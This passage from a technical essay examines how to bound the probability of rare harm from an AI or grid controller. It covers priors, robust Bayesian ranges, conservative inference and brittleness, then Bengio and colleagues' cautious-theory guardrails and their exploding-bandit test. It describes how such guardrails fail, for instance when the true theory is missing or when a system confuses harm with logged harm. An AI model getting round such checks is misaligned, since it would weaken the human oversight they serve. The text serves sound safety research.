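With the second controller, a year with any harm is ten times less likely, but such a year would probably have about ten harm events. A government that could cope with one serious blackout but not with ten would prefer the first controller.

Uncertainty about a shared theory links the grids just as it links successive years on one grid. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a coin. One forecaster thinks that each toss independently has a 1 in 3 chance of tails. Another thinks the coin always lands the same way, with a 1 in 3 chance that it is always tails. For ten tails in a row, the first gives a probability of 1 in 59,049 and the second still gives 1 in 3. *Epistemic Neural Networks*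 (2021) uses the same idea to test whether a neural network's uncertainty comes from a lack of data. A network may give each of two labels a probability of 50% because the image is ambiguous or because the network was trained on too little data, and a joint prediction for two copies of the image can show which.

A controller and a backup with worse individual figures could be safer together than a pair with better ones, if no plausible theory makes both fail. Wen and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a service recommends two of four films to a user who belongs to one of two types. Two of the films each have a 62% chance of pleasing a user of unknown type. The other two each have only a 50% chance, but each type is almost certain to like one of them. Recommending the first two leaves a chance of more than 10% that the user likes neither, while a user will almost always like at least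 one of the other two.

Engineers can therefore make errors by using a predictive probability in a larger calculation as if it were a known chance. Bishop and colleagues point out that the probability of surviving m demands is E((1 − θ)ᵐ), not (1 − E(θ))ᵐ, where θ is now the probability of failure per demand. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate worst-case values for the probability of future operation without failure.

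Treating the mean as the known failure probability overstates the chance of at least one failure over repeated demands, but understates the chance that a component and its backup both fail. Suppose two relays of the same make share an unknown failure probability, which is 1 in 10,000 with 90% credence and 1 in 100 with 10% credence. The mean for one relay is about 1 in 900, and squaring it puts the probability that both fail at about 1 in 840,000. Averaging the squares instead gives about 1 in 100,000, more than eight times as much. The NRC calls this effect the state-of-knowledge correlation, and lets operators leave it out only if they show that it makes no important difference.

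### Probabilities of probabilities

A credible bound seems to give the probability of a probability, and some people have objected that this is meaningless or redundant. Judea Pearl and the philosopher Henry Kyburg discussed these objections in papers for a 1987 workshop.

The first objection, which Pearl describes, is that probabilities belong to claims that observation can settle. After a coin lands, we can see whether it shows heads, but not whether the probability of heads was one half. Frequencies don't help, since we would have to count how often a given proportion of heads occurs. Degrees of belief don't help either, because a person has only one state of certainty about heads at any time, and it is unclear what being certain or uncertain of that state would mean.

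Kyburg (2013) argued in *Higher Order Probabilities* that second-order probabilities "have nothing to contribute conceptually". A person's probability for an event must equal the average of the probabilities they consider possible, weighted by their credence in each, or a bettor could exploit them. To choose between actions, they need only a joint distribution over possible probability functions and outcomes.

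Kaplan and Garrick's distinction between probability and frequency answers the first objection because the lower level of a certificate concerns a rate or a theory. The engineers' credences are therefore about the grid, not their own beliefs. Kyburg's own example is a die that someone may have loaded. A person can have credences about the loading and test them by rolling the die.

Kyburg accepted that the two levels of probability differ in kind, but thought one joint distribution was enough. He was right, and his argument doesn't rule out credible bounds, because they are quantiles of that distribution. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) likewise treats higher-order probabilities as conditional expectations within a single model. Engineers don't need a second kind of probability, but the mean alone contains much less information than the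 joint distribution.

Pearl, following de Finetti, gives the spread a practical meaning. Suppose a dishonest gambler has made a coin, and we have 80% credence that it is fair, 10% that it lands heads 60% of the time, and 10% that it lands heads 40% of the time. Our probability for heads is 50%, the same as for an ordinary coin, so we should bet on a single toss the same way. But we are less sure of the figure, because we can think of plausible facts that would change it.

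It is hard to decide which facts a model should include. De Finetti warned that a clever choice of facts could produce any spread of probabilities without changing their mean. A model with enough physics would predict each toss with certainty, so every probability in it would be 0 or 1. If the engineers' theories were equally detailed and the predictive probability of harm were 1 in 100,000, the 99% credible bound would be zero. Less extreme cases occur in practice. A review of seismic hazard analysis from the National Academies Press compares a simple model, which treats earthquakes as random across a region, with one that represents many uncertain faults. If little is known about the faults, the mean hazard is about the same in both models, but the quantiles differ greatly.

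In *Position*, Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) trained an ensemble of neural networks to classify photographs and averaged the networks' predictions. They then mixed in pictures of house numbers, which the networks had not seen in training. The networks did not disagree systematically more about these pictures than about the familiar kind. Aldomà and colleagues conclude that disagreement within an ensemble cannot measure ignorance of hypotheses that none of its members represents. If a verifier used five equally weighted networks as its theories, every bound with a credibility level above 80% would be the highest of their five estimates. That bound would be too low if all five shared an error that made them underestimate the probability of harm.

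### What a certificate must state

A certificate should state whether its limit applies to the predictive probability of harm or to the harm rate. For a harm rate, it must give the credence that the rate is below the limit and state which conditions, such as the software, stay fixed when engineers imagine the years repeating. Either kind of certificate needs to identify the model and data, the period, the number of systems it covers, and whether those systems share software.

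Both the average probability and the upper bound are also worth reporting, along with how likely harm is if the bound fails. For the controller with two theories, the certificate could read: "Given this model and these data, the probability that this controller will cause harm on this grid in the coming year is about 1 in 100,000. We have 99.9% credence that its yearly harm probability is 1 in a billion, and 0.1% credence that it is 1 in 100."

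## How much of the bound comes from the prior

Whether the grid controller gets its certificate depends on the storm theory's prior. The engineers chose 0.10, which gave a predictive probability of 2.1 in a million. If they had kept the other two theories in the same proportions, the same ten-year trial would have given 0.25 in a million with a prior of 0.01 and 7.4 in a million with a prior of 0.30. The controller meets the one-in-a-million limit only if the storm theory's prior is below about 0.05.

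Data soon outweigh the prior when theories disagree about common events, but take much longer when they disagree about rare harm. Even a century without harm changes the odds between a theory that puts the rate of harm at 1 in 1,000,000 per year and one that puts it at 1 in 10,000 by only about 1%, so the engineers will still prefer whichever theory they preferred beforehand.

### A million imagined years

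The gamma distribution is a convenient prior for an unknown harm rate λ, because the posterior is a gamma distribution too. Gamma(a, b) has mean a/b. After k harm events in T years, the posterior is Gamma(a + k, b + T), and its mean is

(a + k) / (b + T)

With a = 1, the prior is exactly what someone would believe after starting from a flat prior and observing b years without harm, so b is the number of imagined harm-free years in the prior.

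Suppose the controller has run for 100 years without harm, and the engineers want a posterior mean of one in a million. Then b must be 999,900, so of the million years that determine the bound, 999,900 are assumed in the prior and 100 were observed. The prior mean was already 1.0001 in a million, and the 100 years of operation lowered it by 0.01%.

Other priors give the same answer less obviously. Gamma(0.0001, 1) has a mean of 1 in 10,000 and contains only one imagined year. After a harm-free century, its mean falls to about one in a million. The confidence still comes from the prior, even though it seems to come from the data, because anyone who holds this prior starts with 99.87% credence that the rate is already below one in a million.

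If one harm event had occurred during the century, the mean would have risen to only 2 in a million with the million imagined years, but to about 1 in 100 with Gamma(0.0001, 1). Engineers who had just seen someone injured would be unlikely to accept 2 in a million. A regulator could therefore ask for any bound to come with its value before the data and the value it would have had after one harm event.

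### Ranges over many priors

Robust Bayesian analysis, as Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, defines it, is "the study of the sensitivity of Bayesian answers to uncertain inputs". The analyst chooses a class of plausible priors, works out the answer for each and reports the range. A common choice is the ε-contamination class,

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq

where π₀ is the prior that the engineers wrote down, ε is the share of it they may have got wrong, and q is any prior from an allowed set. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied how far a posterior probability can range over this class.

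For everyday reliability questions, the range is often narrow. In *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, Sivaganesan (1993) uses the example of five electronic components that ran for a total of 6,500 hours. With ε at 0.1, the posterior probability that such components last more than 800 hours on average is between 0.91 and 0.96. Sivaganesan allows only priors with a single peak in the same place as the original prior's, which rules out priors with a second concentration of probability far from that peak.

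When harm is rare, the main worry is the weight ε placed on the alternative distribution q. As in Bishop and colleagues' formula for an expert's doubt, a small ε can matter more than the originally claimed probability. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and harm is certain under q, a probability of one in a million becomes an upper probability of about 1 in 10,000 before any data are observed.

How much a harm-free century lowers the upper probability of harm depends on which alternatives the engineers allow. If every alternative has a constant yearly rate of harm, the upper probability falls to 1.4 in a million. The worst alternative then has a rate of about 1 in 100, because the record would be strong evidence against a much higher rate, and a much lower rate would add little to the probability of harm. But if the engineers also allow an alternative in which next year's conditions will trigger a flaw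 that no past conditions could, the upper probability stays at 1 in 10,000, because the record contains no evidence against that alternative.

The upper probability can even rise. In the ten-year trial, the engineers' three theories together gave the full record a probability of 0.50. If a contaminating theory gave that record a probability of 1 and predicted certain harm afterward, its weight would double and the upper probability would rise to 2 in 10,000.

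Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, bounds how far an error in the prior can move the posterior. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Sprungk proves that the distance between two posteriors is at most 2/Z times the distance between their priors, where Z is the probability that the original prior gave to the data. If Z is 0.50, the factor is 4, so the bound guarantees that an error in the prior changes the probability of harm by at most one in a million only if the prior is within one in 4 million of the correct one. The guarantee gets weaker as the data become more extensive or more precise, because Z shrinks.

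Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, from 1996, does without the engineers' own prior. It uses a set of priors that all have the same strength s, which works like a number of imagined trials, and that disagree completely about how many of those imagined trials brought harm. After n trials with k harm events, the lower probability of harm on the next trial is k/(n + s) and the upper probability is (k + s)/(n + s). With no harm, the upper probability is

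s / (n + s)

Walley suggested an s of 1 or 2, according to *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021). If each year is a trial, a harm-free century gives an upper probability of harm in the next year of 1 in 101 with s = 1, or 1 in 51 with s = 2. The first figure equals the predictive probability from a flat prior over harm rates. Using s = 2 instead of s = 1 doubles the harm-free years needed to reach any given limit. These figures are roughly what someone who knows nothing about engineering could justify from the record.

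Engineers with prior knowledge can restrict the imagined harm, but the choice of s then matters in a different way. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) concludes that with s = 2 the model learns too fast when there have been no failures. If experts put the upper probability at 1 in 1,000, two harm-free trials would cut it to 1 in 2,000, although two trials would be very unlikely to reveal a danger of either size. The paper argues for using a range of values of s. With no failures, the largest s in the range determines the upper probability, so somebody still has to judge how large that s should be.

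### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood, Povyakalo, Strigini, Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference for assessors who can defend a few prior beliefs, such as a single confidence claim, but not a whole distribution. The method takes every prior that fits these beliefs, updates each one with the data and reports the least favourable result. Unlike ε-contamination, it does not require a complete π₀ to start from.

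*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* applies the method to autonomous cars. US human drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a developer aimed to make its cars a hundred times safer than that and has 90% prior confidence that it succeeded. How many miles without a death would justify 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers?

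The worst prior puts 90% of the credence exactly at the developer's goal and the other 10% just above the human rate. A rate just above the limit makes the claim false, and harm-free miles take longest to count against it. The prior odds in favour of the claim are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. If the goal is g and the human rate is h, then n miles without a death multiply the odds by about e^((h − g)n), which gives

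n = ln(19/9) / (h − g) ≈ 69 million miles

A classical confidence bound requires 275 million miles of driving. A developer with 90% prior confidence in the goal needs 69 million miles, 206 million fewer, but one with 10% prior confidence needs 476 million. No amount of driving would justify a claim stricter than the goal, because the developer has not specified how credence is spread below it.

A death makes the worst case much worse. Claiming fewer than 4.12 fatal events per billion miles after one death takes 1.15 billion miles with a uniform prior and 3.88 billion with the conservative method. The worst prior now puts the 90% confidence at one fatal event per quadrillion miles, the lowest rate the paper treats as feasible. A death is very unlikely at that rate, so it is strong evidence for the dangerous alternative.

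Conservative inference removes assumptions that nobody can defend, but it cannot make up for missing data. For the grid, even a century without harm barely raises confidence. Suppose the engineers can justify 90% confidence that the harm rate is below 1 in 10 million per year. After 100 harm-free years, their confidence that it is below 1 in a million per year has risen from 90% to only 90.0008%. They would need about 830,000 harm-free years to reach 95%.

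Updating the software adds to the driving required. Suppose the old version of the car has driven its 69 million miles, and the developer is 99% confident that a new version is no worse. The new version then needs another 19 million miles without a death. If the developer is only 80% confident, it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed when it had no driving record. The developer's 90% confidence in the goal applied only to the old version, and the belief that the new one is probably no worse doesn't fully replace it. AI developers who revise a model every few months would often face the same problem.

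An assessor must also choose the prior that is worst for the specific quantity the certificate limits. After one million miles without a death, the prior that gives the least confidence in the human-driver claim gives an expected rate of 1.2 fatal events per billion miles. The highest expected rate consistent with the same beliefs is 39 per billion. An assessor who reused the worst prior for a credible bound to calculate a predictive probability would therefore understate the worst-case probability by a factor of about 33.

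Salako and Muhammad point out that the conservative predictions approach the ordinary Bayesian ones as the assessor specifies more of the prior. The gap between a conservative figure and an ordinary one therefore measures how much the remaining assumptions about the prior contribute.

### Brittleness

In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) asked what happens if the analyst allows every model close to the original. They measure closeness by total variation or by the Prokhorov metric, which also treats two distributions as close if one is a slightly shifted copy of the other. The main condition of their theorem is that the probability of an interval around a possible data point must shrink to zero as the interval shrinks, uniformly across theories and data points. Most models of continuous quantities, such as voltages, satisfy this condition.

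Under that condition, however small the distance, the posterior values from models within it will cover the whole range that was possible under the original prior, if the measurements are precise enough. This holds for any data and any number of observations.

Suppose the grid's meters recorded voltages to many decimal places. Each of the two milder theories then has near-copies that give almost no probability to very narrow bands around the exact voltages recorded. These copies can be arbitrarily close to the originals, but the recorded voltages are overwhelming evidence against them. Replacing the two milder theories with such copies gives the storm theory nearly all of the posterior and raises the probability of harm from 2.1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. Replacing only the storm theory with such a copy lowers the probability to about 6 in 100 million.

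Owhadi and colleagues prove a similar result for analysts who specify only finitely many features of a prior. In one example, an analyst estimating the mean of a quantity between 0 and 1 says only that all values of the mean are equally credible, so the expected mean is 0.5. After one measurement, accurate to within a billionth, some prior that fits this description gives an expected mean of at least 0.99, wherever the measurement fell. But Bayesian inference is robust if the number of possible outcomes is finite.

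Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, reply that no one would know where to put the notches before seeing the data, or believe in them afterwards. In their example, four data points between 0.15 and 0.40 give a posterior mean of 0.26, close to the true value of 0.30. A notched model can push the mean almost to 1, but only if the theories it leaves give such data a probability of about 1 in 10³⁸. Evans, in *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews*, adds that every statistical problem is really finite because real measurements have finite precision. Evans also argues that a class of priors can be too large to be informative, and recommends checking both the model and the prior against the data.

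Owhadi and colleagues reply that the first objection would rule out all robust Bayesian analysis, since the worst prior depends on the data in any sensitivity analysis. That conclusion seems too strong, because an analyst can vary the weights of theories without allowing notches.

Their other argument is better. They require every theory to agree with a reference distribution about the probability of each data point, to within a factor γ. This rules out deep notches. In their example, the upper value of the probability in question starts at 0.5, and after n data points it is

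1 / (1 + γ^(−2n))

With γ at 1.01, a disagreement of 1%, the upper value is 0.88 after 100 data points and 0.99995 after 500. Small errors multiply if they all favour the same theory, and a faulty sensor or a poor weather model could easily make them do so. Engineers rarely know the probability of a day's weather or of a household's behaviour to within 1%, so this compounding is a more serious threat to a certificate than notches are.

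*Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (2015) observes that such problems used to go unnoticed because datasets were too small to reveal small faults in a model. Owhadi and colleagues suggest using coarser models, and describe learning and robustness as antagonistic. The grid example shows this conflict. A record of only "harm" or "no harm" for each year has few possible outcomes and avoids brittleness, but the prior then largely determines the bound. Detailed voltage records could distinguish the theories, but small errors in the theories accumulate over those records.

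### How long agreement would take

Some Bayesians answer worries about priors with theorems on convergence. In *Merging of opinions with increasing information* (1962), David Blackwell and Lester Dubins showed that if two people update on the same data and their priors agree about which events have probability zero, each should be certain that their predictions will eventually become almost identical. Bengio and colleagues prove that if the set of theories is countable, the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the true theory has a positive prior, then its posterior weight tends to 1. They call the question delicate for uncountable sets of theories. In *Wasserman on Wasserman* (2013), Wasserman thought that Bayesians had not adequately answered either the brittleness results or David Freedman's 1965 theorem on when posteriors fail to converge.

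Even where convergence is certain, it can take far too long. Suppose one engineer's gamma prior contains a million imagined years and another's contains a thousand. After a harm-free century, their probabilities of harm are one in a million and 1 in 1,100. These would come within a factor of two after 998,000 harm-free years. Merging also concerns the absolute difference between probabilities. The engineers' probabilities for the coming year already differ by less than 0.001, which is close agreement by that standard, though only one of them would approve the controller.

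Bengio and colleagues also give the average speed of learning. Each independent observation raises the log odds of the true theory over a rival by, on average, their relative entropy, which measures how differently they predict that observation. If the true harm rate is one in a million and the rival's is 1 in 10,000, the average increase is 0.000094 per year. At that rate, the true theory would take about 73,000 years to become a thousand times more credible relative to its rival.

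Engineers can learn much faster from events that are more common than harm, as they did from the lack of large disturbances in the ten-year trial. But this only helps them distinguish theories that make different predictions about disturbances. Two versions of the storm theory could predict the same rate of disturbances but differ a hundredfold in how often a disturbance injures somebody, and their relative weight would still come from the prior.

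If the true theory is not on the list, the posterior usually settles on the listed theory with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. That theory may predict common events well and rare ones badly. Owhadi and colleagues give the example of a normal curve fitted to data from some other distribution. With enough data, the curve has the right mean and standard deviation. It puts the probability of landing at least six standard deviations from the mean at about 2 in a billion, but other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation put it as high as 1 in 36, which is 14 million times higher. They admit that data would soon expose so extreme a case. Somewhat fatter tails, which contain the harmful events, would be much harder to detect in a distribution that looks normal in the middle.

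### Priors based on simplicity

If data cannot settle the choice of prior, perhaps we could choose it by a rule. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed writing each theory as a computer program and giving a program of L bits a weight proportional to 2^(−L). Simpler theories then start with more weight, and every computable theory starts with some, which largely satisfies the realizability assumption.

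But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A theory of storms is shorter in a language with built-in commands for weather than in one without them. Translating from one general-purpose language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator, so the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. It still matters a great deal for a bound of one in a million, because a difference of 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text, changes a theory's weight relative to others by a factor of about a million.

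Suppose that after a century without harm, a theory under which the grid is safe has nearly all of the posterior. Adding the exception "but in year 101, harm occurs" to its program gives a theory that fits the record equally well, so the new theory has a lower weight only because its program is longer. For that weight to be below one in a million, the exception must add about 20 bits. Writing the number 101 takes seven bits, so the rest of the exception must take at least 13. Those remaining bits have to come from the choice of language, since the century of data accounts for only the first seven.

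In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved that a suitably chosen language can make AIXI, an idealised agent with a simplicity prior, stick to almost any policy because it expects disaster if it tries anything else. Engineers who use a simplicity prior should at least calculate the bound in several reasonable languages. If some results fall above the limit and others below it, whether the system is certified depends on which language they choose.

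## Bounding harm by the most cautious plausible theory

Engineers who cannot justify exact weights for their theories could use the weights only to decide which theories are plausible, then rely on whichever plausible theory predicts the most harm. Bengio proposed such a rule in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* in February 2024. Under this rule, the AI should not take an action if any plausible theory predicts that it would cause major harm. As long as the true theory counts as plausible, the AI will avoid every action that the true theory predicts would cause major harm.

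Bengio and colleagues then proved bounds for rules of this kind in the paper where they compare theories to the members of a committee. They intend the bounds for a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI proposes and rejects it if the bound on the probability of harm is above a threshold.

### When observations are independent

Their Proposition 3.3 builds on the convergence result described earlier, so it assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution, countably many distinct theories and a positive prior for the true theory. The cautious theory is the one with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. After enough observations, the probability of harm under the cautious theory will be at least as high as under the true theory.

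The proof is short. Write T* for the true theory, T̃ for the cautious theory and h for the probability of harm that a theory predicts. Under these assumptions, the true theory eventually has the largest posterior and keeps it, and from then on

P(T* | D) h(T̃) ≥ P(T̃ | D) h(T̃) ≥ P(T* | D) h(T*)

The left-hand inequality holds because no theory has a larger posterior than the true one, and the right-hand inequality holds because no theory has a larger product than the cautious one. Dividing by P(T* | D) gives h(T̃) ≥ h(T*).

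For the grid after its ten-year trial, the storm theory has the largest product, 2 in a million, so the bound is 1 in 10,000. But the engineers can't tell whether they have seen enough data for the proposition to apply. Theories that differ only about rare harm can take tens of thousands of years to tell apart. The proof also works only once the true theory is the most probable one. By then the engineers could get the exact probability of harm by using the most probable theory, so the cautious rule would be most useful before that point, when it has no guarantee.

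### When conditions change

A working AI system's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it observes next. Bengio and colleagues therefore also consider theories that are probability distributions over whole sequences of observations. In this setting, the true theory's posterior probability may not tend to 1, but it is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior probability.

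This is because the inverse of the true theory's posterior is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. If z is the next observation, Bayes' rule gives

1 / P(T* | D, z) = Σ P(T | D) P(z | T, D) / [P(T* | D) P(z | T*, D)]

where the sum runs over all the theories T. To find the expected value under the true theory, multiply by P(z | T*, D) and add up over all possible observations. That probability cancels. The rest of the numerator adds up to at most 1, because the posterior weights sum to 1 and so do each theory's probabilities for z. Hence

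E[1 / P(T* | D, z)] ≤ 1 / P(T* | D)

Suppose a coin is fair, and the only rival theory says it lands heads 90% of the time. If both theories start with probability 0.5, the inverse posterior of the true theory is 2. Heads would raise it to 2.8 and tails would lower it to 1.2, so its average after one flip is still 2.

Ville's inequality, from 1939, says that if a quantity is never negative, is not expected to rise and starts at w, the probability that it ever reaches L is at most w/L. The inverse of the true theory's posterior is such a quantity, and it starts at 1/P(T*). Setting L to 1/(δP(T*)) makes the bound equal to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse posterior to a share price that nobody expects to rise. If the price had more than a 1% chance of multiplying by 100, an investor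 could profit on average by buying the share and waiting for that increase.

No general argument could do much better. Suppose the true theory gives a particular first observation a probability of 1%, a rival gives it 100%, and the two make the same predictions afterwards. There is a 1% chance of that observation, and if the true theory started with a small prior, its posterior then drops to about a hundredth of that prior and stays there.

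The guardrail can now work with a set of plausible theories that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, introduced for an AI that imitates a human. Rank the theories by posterior, and keep each one whose posterior is at least α times the total for itself and all the theories above it. This total never exceeds 1, so every theory with a posterior of at least α is in the set. If α is below δP(T*), the true theory therefore stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. Proposition 4.5 follows directly: with that probability, at every time and for every proposed action,

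h(T*) ≤ the largest h(T) among the theories in the set

Unlike Proposition 3.3, this result holds for any amount of data. The δ is the probability, under the true theory, of a misleading run of observations, not the engineers' credence that the bound is wrong given the observations they have.

### A cautious bound below the average

Suppose three theories remain for an action that the grid controller proposes.

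| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product | Posterior as a share of the running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.90 | 10⁻⁷ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
| Moderate | 0.09 | 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.091 |
| Severe | 0.01 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 |

The predictive probability is the sum of the products, or about 10⁻⁴. With α at 0.05, the set contains the mild and moderate theories, and the bound from Proposition 4.5 is 10⁻⁵. With α at 0.005, the set also contains the severe theory, and the bound is 10⁻². So a bound meant to be cautious can be about ten times lower than the predictive probability or about a hundred times higher, depending on α.

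There is no contradiction, because the lower figure leaves out δ. With α at 0.05, the proposition requires δ to be above 0.05, even if the true theory had a prior of 1. A bound of 10⁻⁵ that may fail more than 5% of the time doesn't show that harm is less likely than 10⁻⁴. Like the credible bounds discussed earlier, it doesn't account for how likely harm is under the excluded theories.

Bengio's original blog post suggested rejecting an action if any theory's product exceeds a threshold. With the same threshold, this test is never stricter than using the average, because the average is the sum of all the products. Proposition 4.3 turns the largest product into a valid bound by dividing it by δP(T*), but the result is often useless. For the three theories, with a δ of 1% and a prior of 1 in 1,000 on the true theory, the bound is 10, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed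 1.

### What one in a million costs

A guardrail can let harm through in two ways. The true theory may have dropped out of the set, which has probability at most δ, or it may be in the set and predict a small risk that is within the guardrail's threshold C. The total probability of harm from an action is therefore at most δ + C.

To keep this total at one in a million, the engineers could set both δ and C to 5 × 10⁻⁷. If the true theory's prior is 1 in 1,000, α must then be below 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Any theory with a posterior of one in two billion could block an action by giving harm a probability above C. Such a theory could add at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the predictive probability, a thousandth of C.

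A yearly limit is even harder to meet, because the risk C applies to each action, while δ covers all times at once. If the controller acts every hour, C must fall to about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ to keep the year's total at one in a million.

Removing a dangerous theory from the set also takes a lot of evidence. Suppose the true theory now has nearly all of the posterior, and a rival with the same prior predicts harm in 1 year out of 100. The rival stays in the set until the data favour the true theory over it by two billion to one. If the engineers record only whether harm occurred, this takes about 2,100 harm-free years.

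Engineers who trust their posterior have little reason to base the decision on such improbable theories, because they have only one in two billion credence in the theory behind the veto. The guarantee is more useful to someone who distrusts the exact weights but will assume that the true theory's prior was at least 1 in 1,000. That is a strong assumption, because at most 1,000 theories can have a prior that large. Under a simplicity prior, it means that the true theory can be written in about ten bits. If the true theory took 1,000 bits to write, or 125 characters of ordinary text, α would have to be below 5 × 10⁻³⁰⁸.

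Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true theory's prior, but admit that they have no general advice on estimating that prior. They suggest gathering data before relying on the guarantee, then treating the posterior as the new prior. If the true theory's posterior had reached 0.5 by then, α would only need to be below 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. But the engineers don't know which theory is true, so they still have to guess its posterior.

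### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payoffs. Theirs has ten arms, each described by ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see. Some features are valuable, but the agent doesn't know which. An arm's average reward is the number of valuable features it has, and each reward includes random noise with a variance of 1. The agent starts with equal credence in all 1,024 possible sets of valuable features and uses Bayes' rule to update after every reward. It favours arms with high expected rewards but chooses partly at random.

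If a reward exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the average reward one would expect from the best arm, so the agent tends to choose dangerous arms as it seeks reward. Bengio and colleagues wanted this setup to imitate cases in which a user's profit conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and also ends if the guardrail rejects every arm.

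They compared four guardrails, each of which rejects an arm if its estimated probability of explosion is above the threshold C.

- The cheating guardrail knows the hidden list and uses the true probability.
- The averaging guardrail uses the predictive probability.
- The largest-product guardrail uses the cautious theory from Proposition 3.3, although the observations are not independent.
- The plausible-set guardrail uses the highest probability in the set from Proposition 4.5.

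Over 10,000 episodes, the cheating guardrail allowed almost no deaths (explosions) when the threshold C was small. It allowed many when C was 0.1, as expected, since an agent taking a 10% risk at each of 25 steps would die 93% of the time. The averaging guardrail allowed no deaths at small thresholds and frequent deaths at larger ones, and the agent generally earned less reward under it than under the cheating guardrail.

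The plausible-set guardrail's behavior depended heavily on α. With α near 0, it rejected almost everything, so both deaths and rewards were low, even at larger thresholds. The largest-product guardrail was similarly conservative. With α near 1, the plausible-set guardrail rarely rejected an arm, and deaths were frequent. Reward rose with the extra risk up to a point, but at a C of 0.1 early deaths began to cancel the gain. For intermediate values of α, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. Taking the worst plausible theory therefore had no clear advantage over averaging in this experiment, even though the agent had an exact posterior and the true theory was among those it considered.

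Bengio and colleagues also checked the bound in another 10,000 episodes with random choices and no rejections or deaths. Proposition 4.5 guarantees that the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, which is negative and therefore uninformative once α exceeds about 0.001. At larger values of α, the bound held much more often than guaranteed. But for arms whose true probability of explosion was 0.5, the bound usually underestimated that probability when α was large. The good overall record came from the less dangerous arms. Guardrails are meant to stop dangerous actions, so anyone testing one should report its errors on those actions separately.

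### If the true theory is missing

All of these propositions assume realizability. Without it, the posterior may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin when the only theories available are that it is biased towards heads and that it is equally biased towards tails. If the theories put the probability of heads at 60% and 40%, each toss multiplies or divides the odds between them by 1.5. Each theory's posterior probability then comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely many times. If only one theory predicts harm from some action, a guardrail with a fixed α will keep switching between allowing and blocking that action.

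Bengio's answer is a broad simplicity prior over computer programs, which would include the correct theory, "or at least the best hypothesis that a human could conceive". Published theories would get a relatively high prior because a program could refer to them by a short citation. The AI would therefore be less likely to overlook a danger that scientists have already described. This doesn't guarantee that the theorem's assumption holds, since the best theory a human could conceive may still be false. Cohen and colleagues write that realizability is infeasible in many contexts. They think their imitator would plausibly still avoid a bad event if the model on its list that best approximates the human rarely caused that event, but they haven't proved this.

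The assumption is a little weaker than it looks, because the supermartingale argument uses only what theories predict about observations. A theory would therefore serve as well as the true one if it matched the truth about everything the system observes and overestimated any harm the system does not observe.

Countability matters because, if the unknown harm rate can be any positive number, each exact value usually has a prior of zero, and no positive α is below δ times zero. Cohen and colleagues note that programs are countable, so requiring countability excludes little in theory. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (Kirschner, Krause and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by keeping every theory whose posterior is at least δ times its prior. For a continuous quantity, the ratio of the two probability densities replaces the ratio of weights. A proof in *Confidence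 sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) applies the same supermartingale argument and Ville's inequality to this ratio. With probability at least 1 − δ, the set of kept theories always contains the true one, and nobody has to guess the true theory's prior.

Suppose the engineers start with the gamma prior that contains one imagined harm-free year, and then observe a century without harm. With a δ of 5%, the set contains every harm rate up to 0.076 per year. If they start with a million imagined years, the set contains every rate up to 0.030. The million imagined years that earlier gave a posterior mean of one in a million hardly help here, because the guarantee has to hold whatever the true rate is.

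This method has its own drawback. A theory's posterior divided by its prior depends only on how well the theory predicted the data compared with the average theory. The earlier theory with an exception for year 101 predicted a harm-free century as well as the theory without the exception, so the set always contains both or neither. If the engineers allow every program as a theory, some program in the set will always predict disaster. They could exclude theories with a prior below some minimum, but the guarantee would then hold only if the true theory's prior met that minimum.

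### Harm and records of harm

Bengio and colleagues treat harm as a yes-or-no variable and leave generating data about it to future work. They expect the posterior to cover different interpretations of a safety specification written in ordinary language. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) takes a similar view of specifications. Its guardrail withholds a prediction if giving it would raise the log odds of harm too much compared with abstaining.

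Even with a clear definition of harm, a system may confuse harm with the record of it. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the log will record harm. While the log is accurate, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of data changes their relative weight. If the log fails, the data favour the theory about the log.

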